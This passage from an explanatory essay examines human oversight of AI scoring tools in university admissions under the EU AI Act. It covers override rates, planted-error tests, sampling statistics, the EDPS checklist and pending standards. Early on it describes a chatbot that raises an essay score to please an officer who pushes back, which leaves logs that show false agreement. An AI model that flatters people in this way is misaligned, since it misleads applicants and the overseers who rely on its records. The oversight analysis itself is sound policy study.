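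### Disregarding the assessment

An admissions officer can override a language model's score as easily as one from a model trained for the task, by entering a different score, as long as she has her own view of the applicant. If she has read only the language model's summary of an essay, she can reject its score, but her replacement will still depend on what the model included in the summary.

An officer can also override a chatbot's score in conversation without the records showing it. If she thinks an essay deserves a 9 and tells the chatbot that its 6 undervalues the applicant's perseverance, it may well change the score to a 9. The records would then show agreement, although she overruled the chatbot. They would also show agreement if she started with a 9 and the chatbot persuaded her to lower it to a 6. To tell these cases apart, the provider would have to store the chatbot's first assessment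 and the officer's own score separately, and prevent later messages from changing either.

### Stopping a scorer or an agent

A system that only produces scores is easy to stop. Purdue processed its 1,200 statements overnight and put the results in a spreadsheet, so staff could have deleted the column of scores the next morning and read the statements themselves. Staff are fully able to stop a system used this way, provided that the university has kept enough readers.

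An agent is harder to stop in time because it acts as well as assesses. Suppose the office agent clearing the backlog starts emailing 5,000 rejections. An officer who presses the stop button after 2,000 emails prevents the other 3,000 but can't take back those already sent. Some of the applicants who received them may already have accepted places elsewhere. A stop button satisfies the purpose of Article 14 only if the agent can't send a message or change an applicant's status until a person approves it. If one click approves all 5,000 rejections, the officer can stop the agent but has no real opportunity to find out whether she should.

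## How a university could show that its oversight works

If an officer approves 5,000 rejections with one click, the log shows 5,000 human approvals and no overrides. Apart from the time stamps, it would look the same if she had read every file carefully and agreed with every score. The AI Act requires effective oversight but doesn't specify how a university should distinguish these two cases. To do that, the university has to find out how many wrong scores its officers catch.

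### Why the override rate proves little

The override rate, the share of scores that admissions officers disregard or reverse, is the easiest figure to collect. External auditors found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites this figure as a reason to doubt whether the police were judging for themselves. The doubt is reasonable, but police who caught every mistake would also follow 95 percent of the recommendations if the system was right that often.

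Managers can also keep the rate of overrides low. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, and advisers were allowed to change the result. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

A high override rate isn't reassuring either. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats a need for frequent intervention as a sign that a system isn't ready for use. Green points out that some official guidance instead treats frequent agreement with the system as evidence that a decision is really automated. If a university set its officers a target for overrides, they could meet it by changing scores too far from the cut-off to affect who gets a place.

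*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which draws on earlier work by Langer and colleagues, describes monitoring as signal detection, the task of picking out evidence of a problem from everything else on the screen. Performance at such a task depends on two rates. One is the share of wrong scores that officers override, h, and the other is the share of right scores that they override by mistake, f. If p is the share of all scores that are wrong, then

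override rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f

Suppose 5 percent of scores are wrong, and officers override 40 percent of the wrong scores and 2 percent of the correct ones, for an overall override rate of 3.9 percent. Officers who changed 3.9 percent of scores at random would have the same rate, but they would catch only about 4 percent of the wrong scores. The university can't tell the two groups apart until it knows which scores were wrong.

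### Finding the wrong scores

A university could test its oversight by having officers read a random sample of files without seeing the scores. The sample should include plenty of low-ranked files, because nobody may open those otherwise. Suppose a university leaves 7,000 files unread, and its officers read 200 of them chosen at random and find nobody they would have put forward. The share of such applicants among the 7,000 could still be as high as 1.5 percent, or 105 people, since a sample of 200 would then miss all of them about 5 percent of the time. At GRADE's figure of 20 minutes for a full review, reading the sample would take about 67 hours.

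If an officer disagrees with a score, the score isn't necessarily wrong, because officers also disagree with each other. Two officers should therefore read some of the sample independently. If they differ from each other as often as they differ from the model, the university can learn little about the model from the disagreements.

The EDPS warns that sampling usually happens after the decisions have taken effect, when the harm may already be done. A university can avoid this by reviewing its sample before it sends offers.

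The university can also plant errors and count how many its officers catch. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tells screeners whether they spotted them. An admissions office could put old applications with known mistakes, such as grades read on the wrong scale, into practice files. It shouldn't plant errors in live applications, and the EDPS recommends such tests only where they don't affect anyone. Most of the practice files should have correct scores, so the university can also measure how often officers change an accurate score.

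If officers catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 28 and 54 percent. That is precise enough to tell a weak office from a good one. But the test covers only mistakes somebody thought to plant, and officers who know they are practising may read more carefully than they do in the last week before decisions.

Reading times for each score band are easy to collect because the software already records when officers open and close files. A long time is weak evidence of careful reading, but a very short one can show that an officer didn't read the whole file. If the university says in its impact assessment that officers read every application in full, a median time of 40 seconds for bands 1 to 3 shows that they don't. The university can also combine timing with the planted errors, by giving officers three minutes for some practice files and ten for others and seeing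 how many more errors they catch with the extra time.

In the slowest test, the university follows the applicants whose scores officers changed. If Dan gets in because an officer raised his score, the university will eventually learn whether he graduates, but not how Cleo would have done in his place. The nearest substitute is to compare people admitted through overrides with people the model placed just above the cut-off. With perhaps twenty such overrides a year, this would take many years to show anything. Officers would also have to record their reasons when they make each override, because some overrides serve aims other than graduation.

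### Fifty wrong scores among 1,000 applicants

Suppose a model scores 1,000 applicants and gives 50 of them scores that are too low because of mistakes in their data. Suppose also that officers catch 40 percent of the wrong scores in the files they read. The number they correct then depends on how many of those 50 applicants' files they read.

| Files read | Where the 50 errors fall | Errors in the files read | Errors corrected |
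|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | Anywhere | 50 | 20 |
| Top 300 by score | Evenly through the ranking | 15 | 6 |
| Top 300 by score | 5 in the top 300 and 45 below | 5 | 2 |
| Top 300 by score | All below the top 300 | 0 | 0 |

The assumption that errors are spread evenly is optimistic, because a wrongly low score pushes an applicant down the ranking. In the third row, the university could truthfully report that its officers catch 40 percent of the errors in the files they read. But they would correct only 4 percent of all errors, which is the figure that matters to applicants.

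At 20 minutes per file, reading every file takes 333 hours and reading the top 300 takes 100. Reading the rest takes another 233 hours and corrects between 14 and 20 more scores, or one for every 12 to 17 hours. Some of the applicants whose scores are corrected this way still wouldn't get a place.

The table also leaves out the scores that officers make worse. If officers wrongly changed 2 percent of the 950 correct scores, reading every application would fix 20 errors and create 19. That seems a good reason to leave the scores alone, but it would be less persuasive if the 19 applicants moved only a few ranks and the 20 included people like Ana, who lost thousands of places because her grades were misread. A university therefore has to measure the size of its officers' changes as well as their number.

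Reading a small random sample of the low-ranked files can also help applicants outside the sample. With 45 errors among the lower 700 files, a random 50 would contain about three. Officers would catch one of them on average, and would have about a 73 percent chance of catching at least one. If that error were a misread grading scale, the university could correct it for everybody and run the ranking again. Reading the 50 files would take about 17 hours.

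### What a single programme can't detect

The dispute covers both catching errors and how far a score sways officers when it isn't obviously wrong. Most programmes are too small for a university to measure that influence.

Suppose a programme repeats the coin-toss experiment of Lee and colleagues, with 300 applicants in the group whose higher score officers see and 300 in the other. If about 4.5 percent of applicants get in, the 95 percent margin of error for the difference between the groups is

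1.96 × √(2 × 0.045 × 0.955 / 300) ≈ 0.033

or 3.3 percentage points. Each group would contain only 13 or 14 successful applicants. Showing the higher score could raise the admission rate from 4.5 to 7.5 percent, and the programme would still probably get a result it couldn't distinguish from chance.

| Applicants in each group | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 300 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 |
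| 7,150 | 0.7 |
| 18,700 | 0.4 |

Lee and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.42 points with roughly 7,150 applicants in each group, too few to distinguish an effect that small from zero. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-point effect, researchers would need about 6,700 applicants in each group, or 22 or 23 programmes with 600 usable applicants each. An applicant is usable only if the two models give them different scores. If the models disagreed as often as they did in that experiment, each programme would need about 820 applicants to get 600 usable ones.

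Universities would therefore have to pool their data, and a national admissions agency would be well placed to organise this. The programmes could use different models but would need the same experimental design. However, an average over 23 offices can hide one that follows its scores blindly. Testing officers with planted errors can reveal such an office with far fewer files, so a small programme would do better to run that test itself and leave measuring the effect on admissions to a joint study.

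### Testing people and model together before use

The AI Act doesn't expressly require any of these tests. The impact assessment under Article 27 has to describe the university's oversight, but the university doesn't have to show that the oversight works. Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring a public agency to justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it, with evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm and that decisions improve when they use it.

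The justification starts with whether the decision is suitable for an algorithm. Green rules out some uses, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous, transparent tests, Green would let it do most of the deciding, and accepts that too much human involvement could make the results worse. A well-tested replacement for Denmark's grade formula might qualify. Choosing a class from essays and letters needs a lot of discretion. For decisions like that, people should decide, and they should see a score only if research shows that it helps them. Lee and colleagues' experiment wouldn't meet that standard, because it had no group of officers working without scores.

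The agency then has to test people and the algorithm together. Green suggests starting with laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then testing the staff who would use the tool. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking whether staff override the algorithm differently for different racial groups. It would also have to publish its report and get approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

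This would make the Article 27 assessment a test that a tool can fail, not just a description. It would also add to what Article 14 requires, since a vendor would need evidence that people can catch errors on its screens. Under Article 26, a university would need a plan for monitoring its officers as well as the tool. But if 20 officers each read 50 old files at 20 minutes a file, the test would take 333 hours, more than twice the 145 hours implied by GRADE's figures for a whole season's first round of reading. Universities could share a vendor's results, but Green notes that people's responses to an algorithm depend on local details, so a good result at one university wouldn't guarantee one at another.

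A university could test whether admissions officers catch misread grades, but it would have to decide for itself whether the class they admitted was an improvement. Public approval might be most valuable for that second question, because applicants and schools could object to the university's aims before anyone built a score around them.

### Criteria for the overseer

A university whose officers miss most planted errors needs to know why. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets these conditions:

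- She can change the system's output or its effects (causal power).
- She knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what she can do about it (epistemic access).
- She can choose an action and carry it out, which exhaustion or a tedious job may prevent (self-control).
- She wants to reduce the risks, with due regard for everyone's interests (fitting intentions).

One of their examples is a tool that makes recommendations to an admissions committee. They think causal power over such a tool might require only the ability to disregard its output and report problems to the provider. They also imagine a racist overseer who overrides the tool whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has all the power and knowledge he needs, and his overrides would look like active oversight in the log.

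Articles 14 and 26 cover overseers' power and knowledge fairly well but barely address their intentions. Sterz and colleagues also note that Article 14(4) requires overseers to be able to interpret the system's output but doesn't mention its input. This gap would matter for Ana because an officer could understand her score perfectly and still not see that the tool had treated her 1 as the worst grade. A rule that officers must see the data the tool used would easily close the gap.

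An officer's intentions are harder to regulate. An officer whose job is to pick the strongest class may be reluctant to correct an unfair score if that means admitting someone who looks weaker. A university could have someone else check the scores, but it would have to pay another salary. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* suggests making the work more motivating, which may reduce boredom but not prejudice.

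Paperwork can also affect officers' intentions. Green lists written justification for overrides among the safeguards worth testing, but Sterz and colleagues warn that an officer who has to file a report after each override may let a wrong score stand. A university could reduce this problem by also asking officers to justify a random sample of the scores they accept, so that accepting a score isn't always easier than overriding it.

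Sterz and colleagues don't specify how much knowledge or power is enough, because that depends on the context. Their criteria are more useful for diagnosing a bad result than for proving a good one, since an officer could seem to meet every condition and still miss most errors. The EDPS's 2025 definition is closer to something a university could test, because it requires effective oversight to have a tangible, positive effect on outcomes.

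The EDPS checklist turns much of this into routine tasks. It includes a maximum workload for each shift, regular measurement of error detection and override rates, and authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. It also calls for a review of the oversight procedure whenever the system changes, which would mean every year if the university retrains its model annually. These items would give concrete meaning to "support" and "authority" in Article 26, and the university could include the resulting figures in its Article 27 assessment. For Article 14, the checklist adds confidence scores and usability tests with the people who will oversee the system.

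McClune complains in *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026) that nobody says how to carry out the Act's oversight duty or enforce it. The checklist explains reasonably well how to carry out the duty, but not how to enforce it, and the EDPS doesn't intend it as a formal test of compliance. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions, but the law firm DLA Piper recommends it to companies preparing for the AI Act.

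Some items would take a lot of staff time. The EDPS gives sampling 10 percent of decision logs as an example. For 10,000 applicants, that means 1,000 files, or 333 hours if checking a log entry means reading the file in full. Having a second person independently oversee every high-impact decision could add another 3,333 hours. A university with enough staff to do this might not have bought a scoring tool. It could instead reserve the second reader for files near the cut-off and a sample from lower down.

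### The missing standard

A harmonised standard could make tests like these routine. The only one so far for high-risk AI is EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management. The European Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the EU's Official Journal had published the reference to it, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. A quality management standard deals with how a provider organises its work, so it is unlikely to settle how many wrong scores an admissions officer should catch. EN 18229-1, the planned standard on human oversight, doesn't seem to have followed by early December.

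Outsiders have trouble seeing how EU standards for AI are being developed. On 27 November, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters to applicants and admissions officers because a technical committee may decide what counts as adequate oversight of application files.

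A good standard would be most useful for Article 14. It could require a vendor to test its screens with planted errors and publish the share that officers catch, including how that share falls when they have less time. The standard couldn't impose duties on universities directly, but if the vendor stated in its instructions that officers need ten minutes per file to reach the published share, Article 26 would oblige the university to take appropriate measures to follow those instructions. The university could use the same figure in its Article 27 assessment. It would pay more for the tool, and its officers would spend more hours reading. A university that built its own tool would also have to run the tests.

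Even then, the presumption that providers who follow a standard comply with the Act wouldn't bind a court. Sterz and colleagues expect judges in a dispute to look past the standard and ask whether the oversight was effective in that case, and they warn that a standard built on Article 14's vague list may not survive that scrutiny. A vendor that wants to sell a tool for the 2028 admissions round is probably designing its screens now, without knowing what the standard will require.
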